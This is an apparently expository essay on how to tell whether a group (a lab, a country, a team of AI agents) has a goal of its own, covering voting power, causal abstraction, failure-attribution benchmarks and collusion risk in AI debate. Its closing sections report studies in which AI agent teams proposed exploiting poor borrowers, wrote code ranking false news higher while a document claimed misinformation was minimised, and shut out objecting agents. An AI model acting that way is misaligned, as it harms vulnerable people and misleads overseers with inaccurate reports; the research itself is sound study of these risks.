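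For example, suppose the lab picks the option with the most points, and the three groups' scores total 16 for release, 20 for delay and 17 for shelving. Repairs become more expensive, and the product group's score for delay falls from 5 to 0. The total for delay drops to 15, so the lab shelves the model. A single agent whose utility for delay had fallen by five would do the same. If the groups instead vote on two options at a time, changing the order of the votes can change the decision even if nobody's preferences change. Whoever writes the dictionary then has to translate a new voting order into a new goal or leave voting order out. Jørgensen and colleagues permit either and leave further restrictions to the context, which gives that person a lot of freedom.

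Sharing a goal isn't enough to make a group one agent. Suppose two teams in the lab each choose between an old and a new testing tool, and both want only good test results. The results are worth 1 if both use the old tool, 2 if both use the new one and 0 if they differ. An agent in charge of both choices would always pick the new tool. Two separate teams might both keep using the old one, because a team that switched alone would reduce the value from 1 to 0. The one-agent model is therefore unfaithful. It becomes faithful if each team assumes, when choosing, that the other will make the same choice. Copies of one AI model could also fail to coordinate, even if they have the same goal.

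### The actor and the critic

Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. In the actor-critic version, a part called the critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and a part called the actor picks an action. Neither part has the goal of getting the reward. The actor's goal is to pick the action with the highest prediction, even if that prediction is wrong. The critic's goal is to predict rewards accurately, whether they are high or low.

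Suppose action A has a 20% chance of leading to state 1, action B has a 70% chance, and both otherwise lead to state 2.

| Chance of reward | Critic's prediction for A | Critic's prediction for B | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in state 1, 10% in state 2 | 26% | 66% | B |
| 10% in state 1, 90% in state 2 | 74% | 34% | A |

When the rewards are reversed, the actor and critic together adapt as a reward maximiser would, although the actor responds only to the critic's predictions and the critic only to its own errors. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every set of probabilities. A single reward-maximising agent is therefore a faithful abstraction of the pair, even though neither member maximises reward.

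This solved a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues had discussed. One apparently reasonable diagram of the system treats only the critic as an agent. The usual method of inferring incentives from such a diagram implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, which is plainly wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a one-agent diagram was also accurate but didn't show why.

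The match depends on the critic predicting correctly for both actions, including the one the actor doesn't take. If the critic were scored only on its predictions for chosen actions, it could predict a 26% chance of reward for A and 10% for B. The actor would then always choose A, and experience would never correct the prediction for B. Each part would be doing its best given what the other did, but the pair would miss B's 66% chance of reward. So the parts' goals alone don't determine the goal of the whole, because the parts can settle into more than one pattern of behavior.

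The faction view doesn't easily explain this example, because neither part wants the reward, so neither has won. But the system's designers do want the reward, which is why they gave the critic its target. The example shows that a whole can have a goal that none of its parts has, but not that such goals are likely to arise by accident.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members never change their rules in response to anything and the one-agent description preserves every distinction in the information they act on. (The abstraction must also be strong, which means that every change in the one-agent model corresponds to some change to the members.) If no member's rule changes, the group's rule can't change either. The condition about information is needed because a coarse description can make a group seem to adapt when it doesn't. Suppose a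 clerk always holds back high-risk models and releases low-risk ones, and the description calls both kinds "new models". If more high-risk models arrive, the lab will seem to have become more cautious, though the clerk's rule hasn't changed.

They hope that results like this could help with debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other. Debate fails if the systems collude, so a proof that they can't form a collective agent would be valuable. But this result doesn't cover debaters who learn from each other's arguments, because those debaters change their rules.

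### Countries as single agents

To apply the method to larger groups, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen benefits up to a point from pollution at home but suffers from the world total:

utility = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

Here q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the total for all five countries, and a, b and d vary between citizens. Taxes or campaigns lower each citizen's a. The countries then set their pollution by vote, and the simulation finds an equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by voting differently.

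The one-agent model treats each country as a single citizen with its own values A, B and D. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate changes in the citizens' a into changes in the countries' goals, and tested it on 500 new ones. They compared the network with a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels.

| Voting procedure | Reduction in error | Error of baseline | Error of one-agent model |
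|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

In Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, the country chooses the level with the highest total utility, and payments make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy. The one-agent model is exact in this case because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as each citizen's utility, and the remaining error comes from the network. The country's goal is Harsanyi's weighted sum with equal weights, so the result fits the bargain view as well as the unified view. Under median voting, the country adopts the level that its middle voter prefers.

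A random dictator is a citizen chosen by lot who then gets their way. Both the one-agent model and the baseline do badly here because they can't predict the draw, and the baseline's error is almost four times as large as under the other procedures. The one-agent model's poor result therefore doesn't show that the test detects rule by one person. The test would presumably also fail Ngo's coalitions, which draw one ballot at random so that every sub-agent keeps some influence.

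### What a permanent winner would score

Jørgensen and colleagues didn't simulate a country in which the same citizen always decides, but we can work out what would happen from the utility function. The dictator's utility has the form that the one-agent model gives a country. If we set A, B and D equal to the dictator's a, b and d, the model would in principle predict the country's pollution perfectly, reducing the error by 100%. A trained network would still make some errors, since it would have to learn which five of the 1,000 citizens matter.

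The test therefore can't distinguish a goal of the whole group from the goal of a faction that always wins. For example, suppose each country has 200 identical citizens with a = 0.5, b = 0.05 and d = 0.02, and one country imposes a tax that lowers a by 0.05 for those who pay it.

| Who pays the tax | Country's pollution if it adds up everyone's utility | Country's pollution under a permanent dictator |
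|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Everybody | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Only the dictator | 1.66 | 1.23 |
| Everybody except the dictator | 1.24 | 1.67 |

A model that treats a country as one agent fits exactly whether the country adds up everyone's utility or follows a dictator's. The results differ only when a tax treats the dictator differently from everyone else. Each citizen's tax moves the first country's goal by the same small amount, while the dictator's tax accounts for all the movement in the second. Finding out whose goal it is therefore requires measuring each member's influence separately.

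The test is also easier to pass than the scores suggest. For any pollution levels whatsoever, some set of goals makes them the countries' best choices:

A/B = 2 × (q + (D/B) × Q)

The network could choose A/B freely, using the taxes on all 1,000 citizens. With enough training it could match any procedure that always gives the same result for the same taxes, even one that gives citizens the opposite of what they want. High scores for the first two procedures therefore show mainly that they are predictable. Two changes would each make the test stricter, although a country with a permanent dictator would still pass with either one. Experimenters could let each country's goal depend only on its own citizens, or they could hold one country's pollution at a set level and check whether the others respond as predicted.

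Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a theoretical illustration, and they only discuss how researchers might apply the method to teams of AI agents. The method also assumes that the members have reached an equilibrium. Agents that are still learning may keep adjusting to one another in a cycle, which an equilibrium model can't represent.

### Degrees of goal-directedness

Requiring the best response in every situation is too strict a test for most real systems. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how much a goal helps predict what a system does. It compares the prediction that the system acts at random with the best prediction that assumes it pursues the goal, allowing for whatever level of competence best fits its behavior.

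In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. They score predictions by the average logarithm of the probability given to what the mouse does. The goal-based prediction scores −0.50 and the random one −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, and so would one that always ran away from it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position. A lab that released 80% of its safe models and held back 80% of its dangerous ones would score 0.19 for safety.

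Achieving a goal is weaker evidence that a group is pursuing it when the goal is easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested programs that cross a small grid to reach a target beside a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the best program's score for pursuing it fell, because more routes led there. Similarly, a clean safety record shows little about a lab's goals if almost anything the lab did would have been safe.

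The score depends heavily on which outcomes we consider. Any system that follows a definite rule gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, so measuring a language model's goals with respect to its own text would be pointless. Means can also look like ends. Suppose a lab pursues revenue, and its conduct affects revenue only through a regulator's approval. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the lab will then seem at least as goal-directed towards approval as towards revenue. A goal that predicts behaviour well in familiar situations may also fail to predict it in new ones, perhaps because it was only correlated with the real goal.

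To calculate the score, researchers must also be able to run other policies in the same environment. They can do this with a team of AI agents by restarting it with different instructions, but they can hardly do it with a company, whose goals they must infer from a few decisions that nobody can repeat.

### Information that no member carries

A permanent winner is easier to notice if we look at how information is spread among the members. Suppose we toss two coins and want to know whether they match. We can't learn anything about this from one coin, but we can find out by looking at both. Information theorists call this synergy. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tested for it in groups of ten AI agents.

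Each of the ten agents proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They didn't see one another's guesses or know how many agents there were. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they do better when they take different roles. Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. One gave only the rules, another added a persona for each agent, and the last added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

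One of his measures is

synergy = I(group now; group next) − sum of I(each agent now; group next)

where I is the amount of information that one thing gives about another, and "group" means how far the total is from the target. A positive result means that the group's present state predicts its next state better than the agents' separate contributions can explain.

If the group had a permanent winner, so that its state was always whatever one agent decided, that agent's term would cancel the group's. The other agents' terms could only lower the score further, so it could never be positive. A positive score on this measure therefore rules out a permanent winner, which the one-agent model does not. A low score doesn't prove that there is a winner, because agents who all carry the same information also push the score below zero.

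Riedl compared the results with shuffled data and found positive synergy in all three conditions. This evidence comes from pooling the groups, since only about 3.5% of them passed the test individually at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce. Trios of agents jointly predicted the group's next state only in groups whose agents were told to think about the other agents, and in those groups a trio predicted it no better than its best pair. Riedl concluded that the agents had aligned with the shared feedback instead of forming more complex combinations.

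The three conditions had similar success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that several agents share) alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need complementary roles and a common goal. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites these experiments as an example of how to test the common claim that a team of agents is more than the sum of its parts.

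Synergy alone isn't evidence of a goal because, as Riedl notes, it also occurs in simple systems, including models of contagion. His agents' goal came from the rules of the game, he used only one task, and most of his measures would miss synergy among larger sets of agents. A group that had positive synergy and also fitted a one-agent model would be a better candidate for having its own goal than a group that passed only one of these tests, but a group whose members had struck a bargain could also pass both.

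### Whether agency depends on the observer

All these tests start with someone choosing which variables to include. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, use the example of a thermostat to argue that whether a system is an agent therefore depends on a choice of reference frame. They start from a standard definition that requires an agent to have several properties, but expect their conclusion to hold for other definitions too.

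Kenton and colleagues similarly concluded that a thermostat alone isn't an agent by their definition, because it would go on switching the heater as before even if someone altered the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. For the same reason, an AI model that has finished training may not count as an agent even though the process that trained it does. Kenton and colleagues also found that if a diagram leaves out the outcome an agent wants, their algorithm can wrongly identify the causes of that outcome as the goal.

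In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They find problems with the definition MacDermott and colleagues use and with attempts to find goals in a model's internal states. They suggest that researchers instead study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

This objection matters a great deal for groups. If the head of safety decides everything, "the lab wants a delay" and "the head of safety wants a delay" predict the same decisions. A frame that includes only the lab's decisions cannot express the second description.

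One reply is that something can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, but once the frame is chosen, only one speed is correct. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their algorithm finds the correct diagram once the variables are fixed. They also give reasons to prefer some variables to others. For example, an experimenter should be able to measure and change each one, and no variable's value should logically rule out a value of another.

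Causal abstraction offers another reply, because it compares frames. Given a dictionary that translates between the one-agent model of the lab and the three-group model, whether the two agree doesn't depend on the observer. If both are faithful, the observer doesn't have to choose between them. A one-agent model in which the lab wants safety fails for everyone who uses it if the lab stops testing as soon as tests become expensive.

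These replies are fairly convincing against the claim that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. They don't show that every group has exactly one true goal, and they work only if the observer chooses the variables and the dictionary before seeing the results. Someone who chooses them afterwards can nearly always find a goal that fits.

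## How to test whose aims a decision served

A permanent dictatorship can pass the one-agent test, so we also need to measure how much each member can change the result. Researchers have measured this most precisely for votes, where the rules fix what each voter can do.

### Voting power

Suppose the invented lab decides on releases by weighted vote. The product group has 50 votes, the safety group 49 and the research group 1, and a release needs 51. Safety or research can get a model released with product's support, but the two together have only 50 votes. Research therefore has as much power over releases as safety, even though safety has almost as many votes as product.

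The Banzhaf index measures each voter's power to change the outcome of a vote. Lionel Penrose invented it in 1946, but it is named after John Banzhaf, who later reinvented it. To calculate it, we list every combination of voters that can pass a proposal, then count the combinations in which each voter could defeat the proposal by changing sides.

| Winning combination | Votes | Groups that could defeat it by changing sides |
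|---|---|---|
| Product, safety | 99 | product, safety |
| Product, research | 51 | product, research |
| Product, safety, research | 100 | product |

Product accounts for three of the five entries in the last column and the other two groups for one each, so their shares of the power are 60%, 20% and 20%.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a different count in 1954. In their method, the groups declare their support one after another, in each of the six possible orders. The pivotal group is the one whose votes bring the total to 51 or more. If product goes first, the second group is pivotal. Product is pivotal in the other four orders, so the Shapley–Shubik shares are 66.7%, 16.7% and 16.7%.

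If safety gives one vote to product, product has 51 votes and 100% of the power on both indices. Safety still has 48 votes, but no result depends on them. If product instead gives one vote to research, the groups have 49, 49 and 2 votes. Any two of them can then pass a proposal, so each has a third of the power. Counting votes or seats is therefore a poor way to look for a winning faction.

Both indices exclude voters' preferences by design. The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely. This is reasonable when writing rules for disputes that nobody can foresee, but less reasonable for a lab whose product group nearly always wants a release. If product always votes for release and research does so nine times out of ten, safety's vote decides the outcome in only a tenth of cases. Research's vote decides it whenever safety is opposed, which may be much more often, even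 though safety and research have equal power under the rules.

### Power and luck

A group that usually gets what it wants may still have little power. The political philosopher Brian Barry made this point in 1980 by dividing success into two parts:

success = luck + decisiveness

Luck is the chance of getting what one wants without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying adds to that chance. In the lab's votes, we can count a case as luck if a group would have got the outcome it wanted even if it had voted against it. These are the results when the groups have 50, 49 and 1 votes and every combination of votes is equally likely.

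| Group | Gets its way | Through its own vote | Through luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 87.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Safety | 62.5% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Research | 62.5% | 25% | 37.5% |

If the product group had 51 votes, the safety group would still get its way half the time, entirely through luck. If it happened to agree with the product group on nine releases out of ten, it would get its way on those nine. This luck can last for years, for example if customers keep refusing to buy models that fail safety tests. An outsider who saw the lab delay one unsafe model after another might conclude that the safety group was in charge.

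Decisions that divide the groups are more informative than those they agree on. Suppose the safety group got the outcome it wanted on 16 of 20 releases, but all three groups agreed about 12 of them. The safety group then won only four of the eight disputes, a success rate of 50% rather than 80%.

Disputes can also mislead, because a powerful group may never need to fight. If the product team drops every release that it expects the safety team to block, no dispute reaches a vote and the safety team merely looks lucky. The safety team had power, even if it never had to use it, if the product team would have changed its proposals had the safety team wanted something else. Otherwise, the safety team was lucky.

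### Influence without a vote

Both indices give a score of zero to anyone without a vote, yet such people often decide what a group does. Whoever controls the agenda, for example, can choose the order of the votes and keep a proposal from reaching a vote at all. If the head of product never schedules a vote on longer testing, the safety team can't use its votes, and no defeat appears in the minutes. An observer who studies only recorded votes will then overrate the safety team's influence.

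Control of information is just as hard to see. Suppose three reviewers have one vote each and always follow the test team's report. Either index gives each reviewer a third of the power and the test team none. But a different report would change the result every time, while one reviewer voting differently never would, because the other two would still follow the report. The test team's influence is limited, since the reviewers would presumably reject a report they didn't believe.

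A chief executive who appoints the reviewers can get her way by choosing people who already agree with her. They vote as they think right and can truthfully deny that anyone pressured them. Measuring her influence requires comparing their decisions with those that reviewers appointed by someone else would have made.

We can extend the idea of voting power to people who choose an agenda, a report or a reviewer by working out how the decision would change if they chose differently. The answer depends on both the rules and how everyone else would respond. With a team of AI agents, a developer can find out by changing the choice and running the team again.

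### Rerunning a team with one agent changed

Suppose a team of agents recommends whether to release a model, and one of them reviews its safety. The developer runs the team many times with the reviewer instructed to put safety first, and many times with the reviewer instructed to put speed first, and keeps everything else the same. The reviewer's influence is then

share of runs that recommend release under "speed first" − share under "safety first"

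If the shares are 70% and 30%, changing the reviewer's aim shifts the recommendation rate by 40 percentage points. If both are 50%, the reviewer has no measurable effect, whatever its formal role. Because the experiment changes the agent's aim, it distinguishes an agent that influenced the outcome from one whose aim happened to match it. The developer can run the same test on the agent that summarises the evidence or the orchestrator that chooses the other agents, to measure kinds of influence that a voting index misses.

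The same team may give different answers to the same question, so small effects take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs almost 400 runs of each version. A rise from 50% to 80% needs only about 40. A new instruction may also have effects besides changing an agent's aim, such as confusing the agent. A sensible control is to reword the instruction without changing the aim and check that the results stay the same.

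Interactions between members are a more serious difficulty. Suppose the team recommends a release only if neither of two checking agents objects, and both have instructions to object. Changing one agent's instructions has no effect because the other still objects, so an experimenter who changes one agent at a time will conclude that neither matters. Changing both reverses the result. One remedy, based on Shapley and Shubik's idea, is to change the agents one after another, in every possible order, and credit each with the average change that follows its turn. Each checker then gets half the credit, though the average doesn't show that neither could change the result alone. The number of combinations to test also grows quickly, since ten agents allow 1,024 combinations of old and new instructions. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, observe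 that interactions between agents increasingly shape how such systems behave, which makes it riskier to skip the combinations.

When a team is made of copies of one model, the developer has to change the copies in groups as well as one at a time. If 101 agents voted independently and each was equally likely to vote either way, changing one agent's vote would change the result about 8% of the time. If the agents are copies that all vote alike, changing one vote never changes the result, even though an instruction they all share might control every decision. Reversing a unanimous result takes 51 changed copies if no copy's vote affects another's, so a reversal after changing only five would show that those five persuaded others.

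Agents may often persuade one another. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents built on similar models share weaknesses and tend to reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. A copy given new instructions may go along with the other agents after reading their messages, or may lead them if it happens to speak first. Unless the experimenter also varies the speaking order, the results may depend more on that order than on the agent.

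### Finding the agent behind a failure

Researchers have worked on a closely related problem called failure attribution, which is identifying the agent and the step responsible when a team of AI agents fails at a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called Who&When, which contains 184 failures by 127 teams trying to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled most of the teams, and the other failures came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents.

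Zhang and colleagues call an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. The steps before the error stay as they were, and the later steps adjust to the correction. If a log contains several decisive errors, they use the earliest. Three experts judged from the logs what a correction would have done, without actually rerunning the system. They spent about 84 hours, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own answers, which they settled by discussion.

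Zhang and colleagues then had an AI model, mainly GPT-4o, read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly choose the half that contained the error. Reading everything at once was best for naming the agent, with an accuracy of 53.5%, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Going step by step was best for finding the step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for guessing. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the model almost never found the right step with any of the three methods. With all three, however, it correctly identified which of Magentic-One's agents made decisive errors most often. An agent's general influence may be easier to establish than its part in any one decision.

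Later methods do considerably better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) maps which steps used the results of which earlier ones, then traces how suspected errors spread. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final answer through the handoffs between agents, and gives the judging model full details of only the steps this leads to. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small program on labelled failures to rank steps by their wording, and tests it on TraceElephant, a benchmark of natural failures introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026).

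| Method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best result for each task | Who&When, 184 logs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When, 184 logs | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, with GLM-5.2 | Who&When, 184 logs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA, 1,140 logs averaging 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |
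| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant, 218 logs | not tested | 27.1% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the judging models differ and some of them had the correct answer to the team's question. Some of the progress comes from better models instead of better methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used plain prompts, and their best model found the right step in 39.3% of the hand-built system's logs, compared with a best of 8.8% in the main 2025 experiment. However, the new percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs. The difficulty seems to come from agents working together, since *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out single-agent runs on the grounds that attribution there is nearly saturated.

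Scores are much higher on errors that researchers planted. According to *ReCast* (2026), researchers built Who&When Pro by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. On the text-only part, Duan and colleagues' program finds the exact step 90.9% of the time. It still finds the step 86.8% of the time without seeing the task and with the content words masked, so it may be recognising signs of the planting instead of the error. When Duan and colleagues tested it on agent software that it hadn't trained on, its accuracy fell to 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always choosing the last step.

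The planting method is nevertheless the closest of these to the rerun experiment, because somebody changed one step and observed a different outcome. But it discards every run in which the error made no difference, so the benchmark excludes teams like the one with two checkers, where no single change affects the outcome. *AgentSoV* (2026) reports results for a method on a benchmark in which several faults can interact. The first fault the method identified was correct in 89.7% of cases, but it found the complete set of faults in only 46.8%.

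Some researchers doubt that a failure usually has a single cause. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every harmful step in 289 logs. They disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another might see nothing wrong with starting by writing code. The paper concludes that a judge should offer several explanations, each with its reasons. This objection has less force against a rerun, which shows what a particular change does regardless of what anyone thinks the agents should have done. But the experimenter still has to choose which change to make.

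Tracing an error also means distinguishing the agent that introduced it from any that only passed it on. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the American presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. Guo and colleagues check at each handoff whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully. Adding these checks raised their accuracy in finding the step that introduced the error by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. Someone tracing an aim through a team of agents needs the same distinction, because the agent that announces a plan may only be repeating another's.

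Most of these scores measure agreement with people who read the logs. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't rerun the teams with the identified steps corrected to see whether they succeed. Deng and colleagues offer indirect evidence that their diagnoses are useful. When they fed the diagnoses into a system that writes advice for agents, accuracy on later tasks rose by 6 to 15 percentage points more than with the system's usual feedback.

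Even a perfect method of this kind would identify only who caused a result, not whose aims it served. An agent can cause a failure it has no reason to want by misreading a table, and Barry's lucky group gets a result it wants without causing it. A winning faction must both want the result and bring it about. To find one, an experimenter has to change an agent's aim, rather than correct its mistake, and see whether the result changes to match.

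### Evidence from companies

Investigators have to rely on votes, records and departures because they can't rerun a company's decision with a different head of safety. Each source provides part of the evidence that a rerun would.

The formal rules are the easiest place to start. If no model ships without the safety group's signature, the group can block any release, and a power index can measure how much influence this veto gives it. The index covers only what the group could do, so the investigator also needs to examine decisions on which the group disagreed with others. Unanimous votes reveal little, because they may follow real agreement, a private bargain or a dispute that one side had already lost.

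Records from before the decision can show what each group wanted, whereas people asked afterwards may claim to have wanted whatever happened. Comparing successive drafts of a document can also show who introduced a sentence and who only passed it on, much as Guo and colleagues do with messages between agents. Several people should read the records independently and report where they differ, because In and colleagues' experts often disagreed about the same log. They will still miss unrecorded conversations and proposals that people were afraid to make.

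A departure is the nearest thing to changing one member. Suppose the invented lab delayed four of the five risky models it finished before its head of safety left, and one of the five it finished afterwards. This is weaker evidence that she was decisive than it looks. If her departure made no difference and the lab would have delayed five of the ten models anyway, at least four of the delays would fall before she left about one time in ten by chance alone.

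The timing of a senior person's departure can also mislead. People often resign because they have already lost influence, in which case the lab's conduct changes before they go and stays the same afterwards. Her successor may share her aims, which would hide the influence she had. If the chief executive replaced her to change course, the chief executive's influence explains the change. An absence for unrelated reasons, such as illness, is better evidence, because her standing in the lab didn't determine when it happened. An investigator can also compare her departure with those of other senior people, since any change of staff may disrupt a lab for a while.

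## What teams of AI agents have done

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of AI agents with a single agent given the whole job. It mainly uses models from Anthropic, where most of the researchers work. Each team was made up of copies of one model. If several copies produce something that one copy would refuse to produce, the model's own goals can't fully explain the result.

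### Teams and single agents on the same task

The agents in a team had different roles, could write to one another and worked towards a common goal. Ten of the twelve tasks went to an imaginary consultancy. Shen and colleagues modelled each of its clients on a major enforcement action by a different US federal agency. One client, a bank, asked how to make its consumer loans more profitable and mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poor or from minority communities. It was based on the lender Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims that it had charged minority borrowers more. Managers, specialists and interns exchanged emails about the bank's request, and a communication director wrote the final proposal.

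The other two tasks went to a software team, in which a project manager divided the work among programmers who approved one another's code. One program had to recommend the 50 news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to attract more. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

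Every result got a business score and an ethics score. AI judges graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on how well they served the client, and separately on how well they respected principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. For the programs, Shen and colleagues ran them and measured either views and false stories or costs and missed cases of sepsis. They stress that the ethics score measures only whether a model keeps to the standard its developer published.

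For a fair comparison, the single agent received a list of the team's roles and instructions to imagine the team's discussion before writing its proposal. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams still scored higher on business and lower on ethics on average. In the consultancy scenarios, single agents led on ethics by 2.92 points. This was partly because they refused more often than teams, and refusals score close to 7 for ethics. With every refusal removed, single agents still led by 2.27 points, averaging 5.75 against about 3.5 for teams.

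The bank's request produced one of the widest gaps between the single agent and the team. Shen and colleagues report in their summary that, on scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35. A single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested a financial health programme instead. One team proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes, refinancing their loans every 18 months, and keeping records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators.

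AI judges might prefer cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals. The raters didn't know who had written each proposal and were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' proposals 0.72. The AI judges gave the same proposals 0.42 and 0.85, so they may exaggerate the gap somewhat, but the human raters found a gap too. Only one person rated each proposal, so we can't tell how closely two raters would have agreed.

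### Whether the gap depends on the model

Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, closed most of the gap on some tasks but none of it on another. The figures are team scores minus single-agent scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
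| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 recommended fewer false stories than Opus 4.1, but the improvement was the same for teams as for single agents. Even in the consultancy, a few Opus 4.5 teams wrote proposals with very low ethics scores, for example on swaying voters before an election. Better behaviour by one agent therefore sometimes, but not always, carries over to a team.

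Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps similar to those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in teams. Teams of GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format, so single agents served the client better. Since OpenAI doesn't train its models on Claude's constitution, Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's published standard. They found differences in only some scenarios, including a 1.4-point difference for the bank.

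These results limit what the gap can show about group goals. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 nearly removed the consultancy's profit goal, which suggests that organising agents into a team isn't enough to give the team such a goal of its own. The newest of these models dates from November 2025, and teams of later models may behave differently.

### Constraints that nobody rejected

Shen and colleagues read the teams' records to find out how the ethical concerns had been lost. When a manager divided a task, each agent considered only its own piece, and constraints the manager hadn't written into a piece tended to be dropped. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, but agents that searched the web or projected revenue didn't mention any. The team could therefore plan to exploit poor borrowers even though no agent had argued against protecting them.

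The clearest example comes from the news task, in which agents were told to keep false stories below 5% of recommendations. One agent working alone wrote a formula that lowered an article's score if it looked false. False stories made up 20% of its recommendations, which attracted 2.7 million views. In the corresponding team, one agent wrote in a document that the system kept misinformation to a minimum, while another wrote a formula that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. The team's recommendations were 88% false and attracted 4.1 million views.

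The team's formula gave no weight to views, although the results alone might suggest that the team cared more about views than about truth. The agent that wrote the formula may just have made a mistake, which happened to attract readers because false stories were popular. Shen and colleagues write that neither agent could see the other's work, although all the programmers had access to the same files and could presumably have checked.

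This example fits the by-product reading better than any of the three views. Herbert Simon's account of an organisation's goal as a set of constraints explains it well, since one constraint was lost when the manager divided the work. The manager had a great deal of influence over the result, but this doesn't make it a winning faction unless it also aimed to remove the constraint.

Supporters of the unified view can point out that the consultancy teams reached positions their members wouldn't have taken alone, much as the three reviewers did in the discursive dilemma. However, a team with a goal should also look for another way to reach it when something blocks the first. An experimenter could test this by writing the ethical constraint into every agent's assignment. A team that had merely lost the constraint would then respect it, while one pursuing profit would look for ways around it. Shen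 and colleagues leave constraints on whole organisations to future work.

### Agents that objected

Some agents in the consultancy objected and emailed their colleagues about ethical problems. Colleagues who were busy with their own assignments ignored the emails, then left the objectors out of later ones. Agents that refused to take part were treated the same way. The final proposal drew on the work of the agents who were still emailing each other.

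The faction view describes this well. The agents that carried on had no extra votes or formal authority, but they determined the result by controlling which messages reached the agent that wrote the proposal.

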